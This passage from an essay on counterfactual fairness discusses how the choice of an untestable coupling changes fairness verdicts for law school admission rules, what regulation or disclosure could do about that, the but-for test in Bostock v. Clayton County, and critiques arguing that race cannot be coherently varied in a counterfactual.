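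Plečko and Bareinboim object on practical grounds that outsiders, such as a court or a rejected applicant, lack the knowledge to supply a full structural causal model. Silva partly answers this by saying that counterfactual fairness is meant for people who are building a predictor, not for diagnosing whether existing salaries or decisions are fair. A designer knows exactly how the new predictor works, even if outsiders do not, but is no better placed than anyone else to know how race affects test scores.

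Silva's answer is also hard to reconcile with the appeal to Dawid. Designing a predictor is a decision, and Dawid thinks decisions do not need counterfactuals. He makes an exception for complaints about things that have already happened. The two positions are consistent only if the designer aims to ensure that no applicant will later have a justified complaint of that kind.

### Picking the world in which a system passes

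If the coupling is a choice, an organisation that judges its own system has an interest in choosing one that makes the system look fair. Silva observes that for any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, an adversary can pick a world that fits the data and makes the predictor unfair. The organisation could also pick a world that fits the data and makes its predictor fair.

The law school's two admission rules illustrate how much a fairness verdict can vary with untestable claims. One rule is a flat cut-off of 60, and the adjusted rule admits anyone at least 10 points above their own group's mean. The table gives the share of applicants whose decision would depend on their group.

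| Correlation r | Flat rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 9% |
| 0 | 17% | 27% |
| −1 | 18% | 32% |

A school that prefers the adjusted rule can assume r = 1 and report that it treats every applicant fairly, while one that prefers the flat rule can assume r = 0 and report that its rule makes fewer decisions depend on race than the adjusted one. Both would be using the same records, and no statistical test could show that either had chosen the wrong value.

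If the background variables are independent of the group, a coupling can make a yes-or-no rule give every applicant the same decision in both worlds only if the rule admits both groups at equal rates. The flat rule admits about 16% of group 0 and 2% of group 1, so at least 14% of applicants must receive different decisions in the two worlds under any coupling.

To excuse unequal rates, an organisation would have to change the graph instead, and graphs can make an even larger difference. In Rho and colleagues' analysis of the COMPAS risk score, the graph alone made the effect of race zero despite a 25-point gap. An organisation could also declare some paths from race to its decisions acceptable. Outsiders can at least use evidence and moral reasons to argue about an arrow or a path, but they may not notice a coupling hidden in the form of an equation.

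A regulator could set one coupling for all organisations. The coupling of test scores involves no company secrets, so the regulator would lose little by choosing it without the company's help. Like an accounting convention, a shared coupling would make organisations' results comparable and stop them from choosing whichever world favoured them, but it would not make the results true. If the regulator set r = 1 and therefore required the adjusted rule, but r was really 0, the change would increase the share of applicants whose race made a difference from 17% to 27%.

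Disclosure would be a more modest safeguard. An organisation could be required to publish its graph and coupling before it tests its system, explain the coupling in terms non-specialists can dispute, and report how the result changes under other values. A table like the one above would be enough to warn readers that a finding of perfect fairness depends on r = 1. It takes little work to produce, because analysts can vary the coupling without refitting the rest of the model. Disclosure would still not settle how much variation is too much, and a critic could always ask for a more extreme value. Someone would have to decide which values are plausible, preferably before anyone knew which system those values would favour.

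### What discrimination law compares

American employment law also uses a "but for" test, but usually applies it to a narrower question. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that an employer who fires someone for being gay discriminates because of sex. The Court described the test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. In its example, an employer has two employees, a man and a woman, who are both attracted to men and whom the employer otherwise regards as alike in every relevant way. If the employer fires the man for being attracted to men and keeps the woman, his sex is a but-for cause of his dismissal.

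This comparison holds the employee's qualities fixed and changes only his sex, much as a résumé experiment changes only the name. It concerns how the employer reacts, so the court need not work out what the man's career or character would have been had he been born female. Counterfactual fairness does require working out how a person's features would have differed whenever the protected attribute influences them.

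Federal law also relaxes the counterfactual test in some cases. Since 1991, an employee has been able to establish discrimination by showing that sex or race was a motivating factor in a decision, even if the employer would have made the same decision without it, although the remedies are then more limited.

Even the narrow comparison depends on what stays the same. Justice Alito objected in dissent that the two employees in the Court's example differ in sexual orientation as well as sex. Changing the man's sex but keeping his attraction to men gives a heterosexual woman, whom the employer would have kept. Changing his sex but keeping his attraction to the same sex gives a lesbian, whom the employer would also have fired. More data about the employer would not resolve this disagreement over which comparison the law requires.

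### Whether "the same person of another race" has a definite meaning

Some critics think the applicant's question has the same defect. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2019 that counterfactual tests of discrimination treat race as a trait that can be switched without changing the rest of a person, when it is a social category made up of relations, expectations and history. In 2020, Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extended the argument to causal graphs, where an arrow from sex to a feature represents the feature as an effect of sex. If the feature is part of what it is to be a woman in a given society, it is not an effect, and there may be no coherent way to change one while holding the other fixed. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart concluded in 2021 that social categories often cannot be manipulated in the way that counterfactuals in machine learning require.

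Beckers makes the worry more precise by stating that, in the models under consideration, it must be possible to give empirical meaning to every combination of the variables' values. This rules out any logical relation between the meanings of two variables. For example, if being Black in a certain country partly consists in facing certain expectations from others, such a model cannot treat race and those expectations as separate variables.

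Epidemiologists have had a similar debate. In *Are social causes so different from all other causes?*, Susser and Schwartz (2005) report Greenland's view that race and sex pose a problem for causal inference if a cause is defined by comparing alternative actions, because it is unclear what the alternative action would be. Susser and Schwartz have reservations about treating social causes this way.

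Kusner and colleagues reply by treating an intervention on race as shorthand for a list of more specific changes. Loftus and colleagues add that their comparison of two hypothetical people with the same background variables does not require anyone to imagine one person changing race. Silva dismisses the argument that race cannot be a cause because it has many aspects and no single intervention controls them all. He quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi's remark that many of the statisticians who deny that race can be a cause have worked for the Educational Testing Service, which has an interest in holding that race plays no causal role in SAT scores.

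These replies answer the complaint that race is too complex to change all at once. They work less well against Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who object that some supposed effects of race are part of race itself. The two hypothetical people must share all their background variables, so the modeller must first decide which facts about a person are background and which belong to their race. A specific list of changes avoids this difficulty, but different lists describe different counterfactuals, and the criterion does not determine which list is right.

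This objection is separate from underdetermination. The applicant's question has a clear meaning in all the admissions models, and their answers differ because they use different values of r. Learning the true value of r would tell an auditor which answer is right, but it would not satisfy a critic who follows Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, because that critic doubts that r is a correlation between two well-defined quantities.

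An auditor could clarify the question about Jamal, the Black student with a 3.7 average, by specifying that his White counterpart has the same parents, address and school, but that everyone has perceived him as White since birth. That would not settle the coupling either, because the grades Jamal would then have earned still depend on how his particular strengths and luck would have carried over.

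The two problems therefore need different remedies. Comparing average effects instead of individual outcomes removes the need for a coupling, but a claim about the average effect of race is still unclear if it is unclear what changing race would mean. An experiment that swaps the names on a file avoids that ambiguity because changing a name is a definite action. It also avoids the need for a coupling if the decision-maker is software that can judge the same file under both names.
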